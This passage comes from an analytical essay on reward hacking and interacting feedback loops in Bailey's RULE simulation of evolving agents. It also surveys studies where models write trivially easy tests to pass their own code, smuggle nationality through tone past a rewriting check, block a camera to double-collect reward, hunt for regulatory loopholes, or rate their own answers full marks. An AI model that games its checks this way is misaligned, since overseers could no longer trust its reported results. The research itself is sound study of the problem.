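*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites this result as a reason to evaluate whole policies more directly. In the dilemma, doing so might reveal the incentive Krueger and colleagues wanted to hide, because a policy of always cooperating earns more than one of always defecting.

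### Context swapping and the news simulation

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which gives each learner its own copy of the environment and rotates the learners through the copies. An agent that cooperates then leaves a good position for the next agent. Population-based training compares agents with one another, so cooperating helps a rival and lowers the cooperator's own chance of being copied.

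In both simple tests, this brought failures down to nearly the level without an outer loop. It also stopped Q-learning from ever settling into mostly cooperating. The main exception was a population of ten agents with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

They then simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrives, and a small neural network shows the article it predicts that reader is most likely to click. Seeing the article makes that type of reader more interested in its topic. Readers of that type also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interests them.

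The readership therefore drifts under any recommender, and the experiment tested whether population-based training made it drift further. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with this training and 20 without, each with 20 recommenders. The training acted as an outer loop that selected for accuracy every ten steps. Accuracy rose faster with it, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster, and interests changed more overall.

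A more accurate recommender might cause more drift just because readers see more of what they like, so recommenders should be compared at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60 percent and less when it was below, which suggests that only fairly strong recommenders could exploit the incentive. The overall pattern held in other versions of the simulation as long as the types of reader were about equally common at the start and the mix of readers changed faster than their interests.

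Context swapping had no significant effect on drift under population-based training here, and it mainly hampered learning in recommenders trained without population-based training. As the copies of the service drift apart, their readers need different recommendations, so a recommender that has learned to serve one copy's readers does badly when moved to another copy.

### Later experiments on horizons

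The closest later experiments vary how far ahead a learner looks and do not add an outer loop. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents to maximise only the reward for their current step, which could include an overseer's judgement of how useful that step would be later.

Farquhar and colleagues had a language model write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the test-writing step with reward earned at the coding step. The model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, and its code scored well on them and badly on held-out tests. When the researchers kept the same rewards but credited each step only with its own, the model got less reward in training and did better on the held-out tests.

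Another experiment gradually lengthened the horizon. An agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw the box go in. The agent could collect the reward twice by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. A short-sighted agent did not learn this trick, but agents with longer horizons did.

A short horizon no longer protects a system if the immediate reward already includes the later gain. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with a model that had to remove the applicant's nationality by rewriting each loan application before a decision was made. Nationality predicted the correct decision, so leaking it raised the final reward. In one version, they had a frozen model make the decision from the rewrite and scored the rewrite by how well that model did. The rewriting model learned to convey nationality through the application's tone, although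 it was trained to optimize only one step ahead.

Language models are harder to test with the dilemma. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a proposal by one of the researchers behind the 2020 tests, points out that those tests were designed for learning algorithms, not for models that have already been trained. A model that cooperates when prompted might only be imitating people who cooperate. The proposal argues that it would be more informative to train the model further on the dilemma, counting only the present reward, but reports no results.

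*Coopshift* (2026) did test language models, telling them either that a game was in its final round or that there was a 99 percent chance of another round. Across seven games, the same change in instructions could raise or lower cooperation, depending on the game and the version of the model. These results show how a model responds to being told about the future, but they can't show whether its training algorithm reveals a hidden incentive.

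### Does a mother gain under RULE?

Bailey does not work out whose reward would include the gain from hijacking an update. Readers have to infer it from the published algorithm and settings, which leave one important point unclear.

In the main text, Bailey says that a mother passes updated coefficients to its child, but the printed algorithm also updates the mother's own coefficients before copying them. If only the child's coefficients change, the mother gains nothing. The coins it collects later bring the same reward as before, and it gets the same reward for giving birth whether the child inherits a coin coefficient of 0.3 or 0.9. The child's rewards presumably belong to a separate record that begins at birth, so they do not count toward the mother's return.

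This holds even though mother and child share a policy that learns from both their rewards. In the dilemma, too, the same policy chose both the action that gave up reward and the later action that benefited, and ordinary training still led it to defect. The result depends on which rewards the algorithm adds up when it evaluates an action. For a population of Ents, an incentive to raise the next generation's coefficients may be present, but ordinary policy learning hides it.

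If the program follows the printed algorithm, a mother receives part of the gain, though very little of it counts. The most favourable case is when a mother picks up a coin just before giving birth and that coin turns a shortfall into a surplus. The coefficient then rises by 0.0114 instead of falling by 0.0114, so every coin the mother collects afterwards is worth 0.0228 more than it would have been.

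When the slow rise reaches 107 coins every ten seconds, a population of 100 Ents that collected all of them would average about one coin each every nine seconds. With Bailey's discount factor of 0.99 per step, all of a mother's future coins together would be worth about a fifth of a coin now. The extra reward is therefore worth less than 0.005, compared with 0.3 for the coin itself. For most coins it is worth far less, because an Ent that lives a full 200 seconds gives birth only about four times and collects most of its coins long before the next birth.

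Two other details make the gain harder to learn. Bailey's program divides each Ent's experience into segments of 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds. The usual form of the learning algorithm estimates the reward beyond a segment from what the agent senses. An Ent can't sense its own coefficients, so the estimate can't directly reflect a rise in one of them. The number of coins the Ent is holding might serve as a rough clue, because mothers with many coins are more likely to have raised their coefficients.

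A longer horizon could make the incentive noticeable. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the future coins of a mother with 100 seconds left to live would be worth about eight coins now. A coin that turned a shortfall into a surplus just before a birth would then yield about 0.19 in extra reward, well over half the reward for the coin itself. So a longer horizon might help the Ents survive the coins challenge, but under RULE they could also learn to raise their own coefficients.

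### Would selection favour a higher reward?

The outer loop that caused failures in the simple tests selected learners by their performance score. In RULE, however, an Ent's reward affects its chances of breeding only through its behaviour.

| Process | What it favours | Does it gain from a higher coin coefficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy learning in RULE | Discounted reward within one Ent's life | Slightly, if the mother's own coefficient changes; otherwise no |
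| Selection through births in RULE | Surviving and breeding | Only if collecting more coins helps Ents to breed |
| RULE's coefficient updates | Neither direction; they follow surplus or shortfall | No |
| Population-based training on each learner's own reward | A high reward score | Yes |

The last row describes a hypothetical system in which population-based training randomly changes reward coefficients as well as learning rates. Suppose two learners each collect three coins, but one has a coefficient of 0.3 and the other 0.36. They score 0.9 and 1.08, so the system copies the second learner. If a 20 percent increase won every round, the coefficient would pass 1 after seven rounds without any learner collecting an extra coin. The outer loop would select directly for inflated rewards, even if policy learning never discovered how to inflate them.

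RULE's outer loop also has less control over behaviour than population-based training, which can spread a successful policy by copying it. All Ents use the same policy, so births can't select one policy over another. Births can change only which coefficients and, when evolution is on, which bodies the population contains. *Scheming AIs* adds that outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. This is consistent with the simple tests failing only when populations are large and intervals are short.

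Lineages with high coin coefficients provide another route, similar to the correlation in the Q-learning experiment. Children are born next to their mothers, so Ents near the coins are likely both to collect more coins and to have inherited higher coin coefficients.

Suppose 90 Ents have a coefficient of 0.1, and ten Ents near the coins have a coefficient of 0.9 and each find five times as many coins as each of the others. The average coefficient in the population is 0.18, but the average reward for a coin in the pooled experience is (90 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.9)/140, or about 0.39. The shared policy could learn to chase coins more strongly than most Ents' own coefficients would justify. Those Ents would then collect more coins, and more of their mothers might pass on higher coefficients.

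This route doesn't require a long horizon or selection for high reward, because the policy only has to follow the immediate rewards in its pooled experience. But the high-coefficient lineages must keep supplying that experience, and most of them died out in the coins challenge.

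## When the processes amplify or dampen one another

A reward coefficient can rise even if no single process benefits, because each process changes the conditions in which the others operate. Bailey notes that policy learning, evolution and reward updating could each "amplify or dampen" the effects of the others.

### A formula for feedback

Suppose luck raises the average coin coefficient by 0.01. The policy learns to collect more coins, more mothers exceed their expectations, and the next round of births adds another 0.005. The loop has returned the disturbance multiplied by 0.5, a factor called the gain and written g. If the gain stays the same, the following round adds 0.0025, and the total rise is

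0.01 × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …) = 0.01 × 1/(1 − g)

At g = 0.5, the total is 0.02, twice the original disturbance. Suppose instead that collecting more coins reduces births so much that the coefficient falls back by half of each change. Then g is −0.5, and the total is 0.01 − 0.005 + 0.0025 − …, or about two thirds of the disturbance. At a gain of 1 or more, each round adds at least as much as the last, so the sum has no limit and the coefficient rises until something outside the loop stops it, such as RULE's cap.

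When two loops act on the same coefficient at the same speed, their gains add. If learning returns 1.2 times a disturbance and survival returns −0.9 times, the combined gain is 0.3 and the total response is about 1.4 times the disturbance. A strong restraint can still fail if it arrives late. If survival has no effect for the first five rounds, learning alone will by then have produced a rise about ten times the size of the original disturbance.

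The gain can also change during a run. The loop that kills a population gets stronger as the population shrinks, because each death raises the survivors' shares of the available coins by a larger fraction. If ten of 100 Ents die, each survivor's share grows by 11 percent, but if ten of 20 die, it doubles.

### Separating selection from updating

The average coefficient in a population can change because some parents leave more offspring than others, or because offspring differ from their parents. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates these two causes:

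Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a parent's coefficient, w is its number of offspring, Δz is the offspring's coefficient minus the parent's, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures selection, through the covariance between coefficients and offspring numbers. The second term measures transmission, which in RULE means reward updating.

Selection can lower the average coefficient even when updating raises the coefficient at every birth. Suppose a population has two groups of equal size, with coefficients of 0.2 and 0.4. Members of the first group leave three offspring each, members of the second leave one, and updating adds 0.02 at every birth. The parents' average is 0.3. Without updating, the offspring's average would be (3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.4)/4 = 0.25, so selection contributes −0.05. Updating contributes +0.02, which makes the new average 0.27.

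Selection can do this only while the population varies. Its term is the variance of the coefficient times a slope, the change in relative offspring number per unit of the coefficient. In the example, the variance is 0.01 and the slope is −5. If the groups had coefficients of 0.29 and 0.31 with the same slope, selection would contribute only −0.0005, and the upward push from updating would be forty times as strong. If every member had the same inflated coefficient, selection would contribute nothing, however much harm the coefficient did.

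Bailey's "majority vote" belongs mostly to the transmission term. Each birth moves the coin coefficient up or down by 0.0114. If 60 percent of births come from mothers with fewer coins than expected, updating lowers the average by 0.0114 × (0.6 − 0.4), or about 0.0023 per generation. The fall from 0.3 to 0.03 would then take roughly 118 generations without selection. Lineages with high coefficients may also have left fewer daughters, which would have sped up the fall. Bailey reports only the combined result, so the relative size of the two effects is unknown.

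Transmission can override selection entirely. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (Farzulla, 2026) uses a related equation that combines differences in growth with transfers between types. Suppose every offspring, whatever its parent's type, has a 1 percent chance of being type A and is otherwise type B. The population settles at 1 percent A even if A breeds much faster. But if copying is mostly faithful, with only a tenth of all offspring taking a type at random, and A leaves twice as many offspring as B, the same equation gives A about 90 percent of the population.

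The method of inheritance also affects how much variation remains for selection to act on. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) applied population genetics to generations of AI models trained on their predecessors' output. Training a child on the average of its parents' outputs cancelled the benefit of having several parents, which matches a nineteenth-century objection to Darwin. If offspring averaged the coefficients of two unrelated parents, half the variance would disappear in each generation, and about 3 percent would remain after five. RULE avoids this loss because it copies coefficients from the mother alone.

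Gilestro also found that outside information can restrain drift. A learner retrained on its parent's output behaves exactly like the Wright–Fisher model, the standard description of random changes in a finite population. Verified real data added in each generation act like immigrants, and their effect depends on their number rather than their share of the training set. Ten real examples should therefore help about as much among 10,000 artificial ones as among 100, because the larger set also drifts more slowly. This is encouraging for outside checks, but the result concerns random drift. Countering a reward that pushes steadily in one direction might take much more outside data.

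Researchers have begun to do similar accounting for the behaviour of language models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, verified the framework empirically across several training pipelines and models. They want to explain why misaligned traits spread using measurements instead of qualitative arguments, so that developers can address the cause.

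The Price equation gives a simplified picture of one such pressure. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and that flattering answers earn an average reward of 0.6 while the others earn 0.4. If training made each answer more or less common in proportion to its reward, flattery would rise from 50 to 60 percent in one round. Real training, however, changes parameters that all answers share, so training on one question can change the answers to others. For a system like RULE, the equation would need another term because the reward for flattery would also change.

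### Adding evolution to RULE

The table compares Bailey's runs with and without evolution of the Ents' bodies.

| Condition | Coin supply | Without evolution | With evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy, fixed reward | Slow rise | All died, after 6,192 s on average | All died, after 4,940 s |
| Frozen policy, fixed reward | Fast rise | All died, after 5,020 s | All died, after 3,920 s |
| Learning, fixed reward | Slow rise | All died, after 9,970 s | All died, after 8,930 s |
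| Learning, fixed reward | Fast rise | All died, after 7,925 s | All died, after 5,940 s |
| Learning with RULE | Slow rise | 80% of 10 survived | 75% of 12 survived |
| Learning with RULE | Fast rise | 83% of 12 survived | All 12 died, after 7,340 s |

Evolution shortened the mean survival time by 10 to 25 percent in all four comparisons with a fixed reward. Each condition had ten runs, and the ranges of collapse times overlap in every comparison, so no single difference is conclusive. Bailey reports only some evidence of a harmful effect for populations with a frozen policy.

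The result for RULE under the fast rise is much clearer. Ten of 12 populations survived without evolution and none of 12 with it, a difference that chance would produce less than once in ten thousand comparisons. RULE still seems to have helped the evolving populations a little, since they lasted 24 percent longer on average than those with evolution, learning and a fixed reward. Their survival times varied widely, however. One died after 2,150 seconds, when the supply had reached only about 40 coins every ten seconds, and another lasted 14,050 seconds.

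Under the slow rise, evolution made no detectable difference to the survival rate, but the surviving populations eventually became the largest in any of Bailey's experiments. For about 11,000 seconds, they collected coins much as populations with RULE alone did. From about 14,000 seconds they grew rapidly, and they eventually collected coins as fast as the coins appeared. The fast schedule adds coins only 44 percent faster than the slow one.

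The survivors had very different bodies from the founders. This table compares them with Ents that evolved under a constant supply of coins, with a frozen policy and a fixed reward.

| Inherited trait | Starting value | Constant supply, evolution only | Rising supply, evolution with learning and RULE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum mass (kg) | 25 | 36 | 13.6 |
| Maximum lifespan (s) | 200 | 193 | 118 |
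| Size at which breeding can start, as a share of maximum mass | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Size of offspring, relative to the mother | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Stomach capacity, as a share of lean mass | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Energy reserve | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

Under constant supply, the Ents evolved to be larger, with bigger reserves and bigger offspring. Under the coins challenge, they became small, short-lived and able to breed very early. Their minimum size for breeding fell almost to 0.2, the lowest value the program allows. The runs with coins also had learning and RULE switched on, so the table can't show which of the three caused the change.

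The new bodies do let Ents spend more of their time on coins, because they need less food to reproduce. At the starting values, an Ent had to reach 18.75 kilograms before it could breed, five times the weight of the smallest newborn. At the evolved averages, it could breed at about 3.1 kilograms, which is less than the founders weighed at birth. Its offspring would weigh about 1.1 kilograms and would need to gain only about two more before breeding.

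Evolution changed behaviour here without raising the reward for it. The coin coefficient finished at 0.03 on average, the same as with RULE alone under the slow rise. At 20,000 seconds the supply was about 204 coins every ten seconds, so a population collecting them all would have earned a total coin reward of about 6 in that time. The founders could earn at most 3, from ten coins worth 0.3 each. The maximum total roughly doubled even though the reward per coin fell by nine tenths. Whether this should count as reward hacking depends on what the reward was for.

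RULE and evolution could also have helped each other. RULE changes a coefficient only at a birth, so Ents that breed younger can update their rewards more often. If smaller Ents bred younger, evolving smaller bodies would have sped up RULE, which had kept the population alive while those bodies evolved. Bailey does not report the generation times that would confirm this.

### Why the faster rise was fatal

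Bailey attributes the difference to the relative speeds of the processes. In the populations that died, average gene values had changed little before the collapse, but the genes had become more varied, with relative standard deviations about 25 percent larger. Bailey suggests that this variation was harmful overall, because helpful combinations of genes gave a small benefit while harmful ones killed Ents already under stress from the coins. Once numbers started to fall, the growing share of coins for each survivor completed the collapse. Under the slow rise, RULE had time to reduce coin-chasing first, and evolution could then improve the survivors' bodies.

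The runs with RULE switched off and a fixed reward fit this explanation. Evolution shortened survival in those runs too, so this effect does not require a conflict between evolution and reward updating. Evolution may have moved every population closer to a threshold that most populations with RULE alone had stayed above.

Theory also gives a reason to expect losses during adaptation. *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection* (McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues, 2026) revisits Motoo Kimura's 1961 observation that a lineage that is still adapting has lower average fitness than one that has already adapted. Suppose ten Ents in a population of 100 carry a gene that lets them replace themselves exactly, while the other 90 halve in number each generation. The population falls to 55, then to about 33, and eventually to ten. If only one Ent had carried the gene, the population would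 have ended up depending on a single lineage, which an accident could wipe out.

McGee and colleagues found that Kimura's own model did not match selection experiments with the bacterium *E. coli*. They recovered the basic relationship using "regret", a concept from learning theory that here means the fitness a lineage loses while it adapts. Their bounds hold even if the environment changes arbitrarily. They also found that selection acquires information more efficiently than comparable processes in complex environments, so evolution is not the only process that incurs this loss. A policy that is still learning, or a coefficient that is still falling, can impose a similar loss.

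But the same collapse could have other causes. RULE's expectations came from Ents with the founders' bodies. An Ent that inherits a larger stomach may eat more than expected and pass on a higher food coefficient, whether or not food has become more useful. This could make reward updates less reliable just when the population needs them. There is some sign of this in the slow-rise survivors, whose food coefficients ranged from 0.20 to 0.62 with evolution and from 0.22 to 0.42 without. The shared policy must also control a wider variety of bodies. A run in which body traits varied at random but were not inherited would show how much of the harm comes from variation alone.

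### Loopholes and patches

RULE amplifies some changes in reward, so a natural remedy is to withdraw the reward from any behaviour that exploits it. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this kind in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated settings based on social rules, such as financial or immigration regulations, and trained a language model to get good outcomes in them without telling it to look for loopholes.

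Each round of training works as follows:

1. The model reads the regulation, the scoring rules and a list of patches, which are extra rules that close known loopholes. It proposes a group of strategies.
2. A second language model, which does not train, converts each strategy into actions and calculates the outcome.
3. A strategy that breaks a patch gets no reward. A permitted strategy gets 1 point if it beats the best previous outcome and 0.5 if it doesn't, plus up to 1 point for its rank in the group.
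4. Each successful loophole becomes a new patch, and the list grows.

The feedback on any one loophole is strongly negative. A strategy that sets a new record and has a rank score of 0.8 gets 1.8, but once a patch forbids it, the same strategy gets 0. Even without a patch, it would no longer count as an improvement.

However, the search for loopholes continued, because each patch removed one source of reward and led the model to look for another. Liu and colleagues report that the later loopholes were subtler and harder to detect. Larger penalties and other restraints on training slowed the search but did not stop it. Patches written by language models often closed a shallow exploit but left the underlying weakness in place.

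In 32 of the settings, Liu and colleagues took a real regulation and removed the amendments that later closed its loopholes. The loopholes rediscovered during training matched 61 percent of those amendments, and 91 percent of the strategies found matched a real amendment. The loopholes also tended to appear in the order lawmakers had closed them.

Without training, a model that saw the same kind of growing patch list matched 43 percent of the amendments, and one that sampled all its strategies in a single pass, with no patches, matched 54 percent. So a changing reward did not make a fixed model better at finding loopholes, while a model that learned from the changes did much better. These three results do not show how well a trained model would have done without patches.

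The scores are reasonably trustworthy as measures of loopholes. The automatic judge agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sample matches, and a separate test suggested that the model was exploiting the regulations rather than the simulator's biases. But the system rewarded novelty as well as good outcomes, since a permitted strategy earned the full bonus only if it beat the record, and this may explain some of the continued search. EvoRS, which also repairs a reward during training, did reduce hacking, but it tested each repair before adopting it.

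The difference between the two cases matters for any claim that negative feedback prevents hijacking, because a rule can dampen each exploit while the system keeps producing new ones.

### Different endings from the same start

Strong amplification should make repeated runs diverge, because small chance differences early in training grow into large ones. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) provides an example. A small language model answered 2,400 questions, mostly about itself, and gave each answer a reward from 0 to 9 with no criteria. Each rating reply was itself rewarded only for naming a valid number, so training never directly favoured higher ratings.

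Zhong ran this experiment 60 times from the same model, with the same questions in the same order. Half the runs used one wording of the rating request, and half used another. Every run ended with a different result. Some models produced claims of human-like feelings or love for the universe, others produced strings of hyphenated words, and at least one learned to write that its own answer deserved full marks.

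This was a toy project, and ordinary training also varies between runs, so measuring how much of the divergence came from self-rating would require a comparison with a fixed reward. Still, the divergence contrasts with the coins challenge, where lineages branched early but the average coin coefficient finished between 0.02 and 0.06 in every surviving population. That agreement suggests the processes together were dampening differences.

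### When one reward crowds out another

Feedback can also change the balance between reward components when their coefficients stay fixed. GRPO, a common method for training language models, adds up the components, compares each answer's total with the totals of other answers to the same prompt, and divides the difference by the spread of those totals. The component that varies most across the answers then has the most influence.

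Suppose a translation's readability score has a standard deviation of 10 within a group, its accuracy score has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Readability then accounts for 99 percent of the variance in the total reward. A translation one standard deviation above average on readability gains ten times as much as one equally far above average on accuracy. The policy can therefore keep raising its total reward while accuracy stagnates or falls.

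*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) identified this problem as a form of reward hacking, in which training improves one objective at the expense of the others. The method standardises each component separately before adding them, so that all have equal influence. This makes the effective coefficients depend on the policy. If nearly all translations become accurate and the standard deviation of accuracy falls from 1 to 0.1, a given difference in accuracy counts for ten times as much. The method therefore limits the influence of the component with the largest spread, but it can also magnify trivial differences in a component the policy has almost mastered.

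### Evolution strategies and gradient training

Some researchers propose replacing gradient-based reinforcement learning with evolution strategies. These methods make many slightly altered copies of a model, score each copy, and move the model's parameters towards the alterations that scored well. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models trained this way were less prone to reward hacking than those trained with standard reinforcement learning.

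Evolution strategies may avoid fragile exploits because they optimise the average reward across many slightly altered copies of a model. Suppose an exploit earns 10 points in 5 percent of the copies and nothing in the rest. It averages 0.5 points, so an honest strategy that reliably earns 1 point will beat it. A gradient method that trains a single model could settle on the exploit, since that one model can earn the full 10 points.

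The argument fails for exploits that still work after small changes to the model. If the same exploit worked in half the copies, its average score would be 5, well above that of the honest strategy. Padding an answer or flattering a reader could well be this robust, because neither requires precise settings. Evolution strategies also score each copy on all the reward it receives during an evaluation. If a long evaluation includes changes to the reward, this scoring may favour copies that raise the reward early and benefit later, much as population-based training favoured agents that cooperated with their future selves.

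## What controlled tests can show about reward hacking

Whether one training method hacks its reward less than another depends on how hacking is defined. Formal definitions compare the training reward with the reward the designer intended. RULE has only the training reward, so testing for hacking in Bailey's simulation requires first choosing a stand-in for the intended one.

### Definitions that need a true reward

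Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a widely cited definition of reward hacking in 2022. A proxy reward function and a true reward function are a hackable pair if some change of policy would raise the expected return under the proxy and lower it under the true reward.

Small differences are enough to make a pair of rewards hackable. Suppose the true reward gives 1 for an item of food and 0.3 for a coin, while the proxy gives 1 and 0.4. Collecting three coins instead of one item of food raises the proxy reward from 1 to 1.2 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.9. By this standard, almost any change RULE makes to a coefficient creates a reward that is hackable relative to the old one, whether the change helps or harms the Ents.

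Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this too restrictive, since a proxy counts as unhackable only if it matches the true reward up to scaling. They also want to exclude absurd proxies. An agent trained on the exact opposite of the true reward will do badly, but it hasn't hacked anything, because that reward was never a reasonable proxy.

Their own definition starts from a base policy, which represents the behaviour a designer has in mind when choosing the proxy. Let P be the proxy reward and T the true reward for a single step. Their correlation over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy is

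r = E[(P − P̄)(T − T̄)] / (σ_P σ_T)

where a bar marks an average and σ is a standard deviation. The proxy is reasonable if r is above zero. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy did.

In a traffic simulation, a designer who wants shorter commutes might reward a few self-driving cars for the average speed of all vehicles. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when Laidlaw and colleagues trained the cars on speed alone, the correlation broke down and commutes became worse than under the base policy. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic control and blood-sugar regulation, and in a language model trained on human feedback.

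Whether a run counts as reward hacking can depend on the choice of base policy. The Ents that kept learning under a fixed reward died out collecting coins. If survival time is the true reward and the frozen starting policy is the base, they outlasted the populations with the frozen policy, so they failed to adapt to a changed world but didn't hack their reward. If the standard is instead how the frozen policy did before the coin supply rose, the same runs count as hacking.

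Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, define hacking for a single update. Changing the policy from π to π′ induces hacking if

J_R(π′) > J_R(π) but J_R*(π′) < J_R*(π)

where J is the expected return, R is the training reward and R* is the intended one. This suits a population that never stops learning, but it assumes that R stays the same across the update. Under RULE, reward can also rise because a coefficient has changed. If an Ent's coin count goes from c to c′ while the coefficient goes from θ to θ′, the change in its coin reward splits into two parts:

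θ′c′ − θc = θ(c′ − c) + (θ′ − θ)c′

The first part comes from behaviour and the second from the coefficient. In a pure ratchet, the first part is zero and the second is positive.

All three definitions need a true reward. Bailey refers to a measure of success that the updates should serve, but calls it unobservable and doesn't expect anyone to find a unique one for a real open-ended system. We can still compare RULE's results with several candidate measures and see whether they agree.

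### Two outcomes judged by three yardsticks

Two of Bailey's results could look like reward hacking. In one, evolution, learning and RULE together produced a very large population that collected coins as fast as they appeared. In the other, Ents came to live on vitamins, and the coefficient for collecting them rose to its cap.

| Yardstick | Large population collecting nearly every coin | Populations living on vitamins |
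|---|---|---|
| Reward at the starting coefficients | The population's total coin reward rises about twentyfold; the change per Ent is unclear | Probably rises, because each vitamin still counts for 0.3, although Ents eat less |
| Survival of the population | Nine of 12 populations survive a rise that was always fatal without RULE | All 12 survive, but with no fixed-reward comparison |
| Designer's intent | Passes the survival test without giving up coins | Passes, unless the designer also wanted Ents that could live without vitamins |

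Neither outcome counts as hacking by the first two yardsticks, so any objection has to be based on the third. Bailey says a population can overcome the coins challenge only by abandoning a behaviour it was rewarded for, but the large population overcame it while collecting more coins than ever. That is a success if the aim was survival and a failure if the aim was to make the Ents stop wasting time on coins.

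Bailey suggests that the large population may be an example of "reward co-operation" between the processes, rather than of one process hacking the reward. The equation above gives this some support. As the supply grew from 10 to about 204 coins every ten seconds, the total coin reward available roughly doubled, from 3 to 6. Collecting more coins added about 58 to the total, and the lower coefficient took away about 55, whereas a hijacked update would have raised the coefficient and so added to the total.

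Neither process produced this outcome alone, since populations without evolution left many coins on the ground and those without RULE died out.

However, "co-operation" may describe the result better than the mechanism. Selection favoured Ents that could breed in a world full of distractions, and RULE lowered the reward for coins. Only policy learning pushed Ents towards coins, and with a coefficient of 0.03 the push was weak. The population may have collected every coin simply because it had so many Ents to pick up the ones nearby. A larger population also makes coins less dangerous. If 400 Ents shared 204 coins every ten seconds, each would get about one coin every 20 seconds, the same rate as 100 Ents sharing 50 coins every ten seconds. Growth would then have reduced the distraction for each Ent, reversing the feedback that destroyed the shrinking populations. The exact size of the final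 population would help to test this explanation, but Bailey's text doesn't give it.

### Bailey's check for hacking

Bailey also looked for hacking directly in populations with learning, RULE and evolution all switched on and a constant supply of ten coins every ten seconds. Of the six coefficients that could change, the one for reproduction started at its maximum of 1, and the other five had room to rise. Bailey saw no systematic increase in the coefficients.

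These runs were probably long enough to reveal a strong runaway. To reach the cap, the coin coefficient needs 62 upward steps, the food coefficient 79, and the coefficients for cakes, service and skill 237 each. With the stronger vitamin, the coefficient rose by a net step about every 65 seconds. At that rate, 237 steps would take about 15,400 seconds, and runs could last 20,000 seconds. The check is therefore evidence against a fast, consistent rise under these conditions.

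The conditions were unusually calm, though. Bailey had measured the Ents' inherited expectations at the same coin supply, so an average mother would at first just match them. A ratchet can start only after a run of surpluses, which was much more likely in the coins challenge.

The coefficients could also have changed a lot without a systematic increase. The ratchet works in both directions, so if a coefficient rose sharply in half the populations and fell sharply in the other half, the average might hardly change. Bailey doesn't report how widely the coefficients varied in these runs.

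Hacking might also occur without any change in the coefficients. For example, an Ent receives the −1 penalty for early death if it dies before its genetically determined maximum age, which evolution can change. In the large coin-collecting population, that maximum fell from 200 to 118 seconds, so an Ent that died at 120 would typically no longer have died early. Rewards can rise in this way with the pain coefficient fixed and no Ent living longer. Any selection for a lower maximum age would not be due to the higher rewards, but checking only the coefficients would miss the change.

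The biggest weakness is that the check has no positive control, a condition in which hacking is known to be possible and advantageous. Bailey did use one for the coins challenge, first confirming that enough coins could kill a population. Without the equivalent for hacking, we can't tell whether the Ents had no way to inflate their rewards, had a way but missed it because of their short horizon, or were restrained by the need to survive. Only the last would support Bailey's suggestion that the need to survive limits hacking.

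The number of runs matters too, and Bailey doesn't state it for this check. There were ten runs of the corresponding control with evolution alone, and 12 of each coins challenge with all three processes. If the check also had ten runs and none showed hacking, the true rate could still be fairly high. When hacking occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing none in ten is (1 − p)¹⁰. This falls to 5 percent when

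p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If ten runs show no hacking, it could still occur in up to 26 percent of runs, at 95 percent confidence. Twelve runs without hacking would lower that limit to 22 percent, and bringing it below 5 percent would take 59. The thousands of births within each run do little to lower the limit, because all the Ents in a run share one policy and one history.

### Planting a hack

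One way to build a positive control is to plant a hack and see whether training finds it. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a cheap version. The researchers trained a small Llama model with a billion parameters to write short texts under rules such as "do not use any commas". They also secretly rewarded an arbitrary word, such as "silver":

reward = (1 − w) × task score + w × hidden score

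The hidden score is 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't, and w is its weight, so nobody has to judge whether the model has hacked the reward. Setting w to zero gives a control with the same task and no hack. A run of 100 training steps took half an hour and cost 64 cents.

In the first experiment, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, with no other rules to follow. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56 percent of the stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31 percent and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16 percent and had reached 47.7 percent by step 100, when it was still rising.

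Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe and that rare hacks just take longer. This is probably right for a run of unlimited length, but a hack has to occur at least once before training can reinforce it. If each step used 128 stories, a word with a starting rate of 0.16 percent would have appeared about 20 times in 100 steps even without any learning. A word with a starting rate of one in a million stories would most likely not have appeared at all. The lowest rates are also uncertain. All the published percentages are consistent with a sample of 640 stories, and if that was the sample size, the figure for "Tuesday" is based on a single story.

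The next experiment changed the difficulty of the task and kept the hidden word the same.

| Version of the task | Task score during training | Steps until half of the texts contained the word |
|---|---|---|
| Must satisfy every rule to score | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Satisfying any one rule is enough | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
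| Average over seven rules | Rises from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

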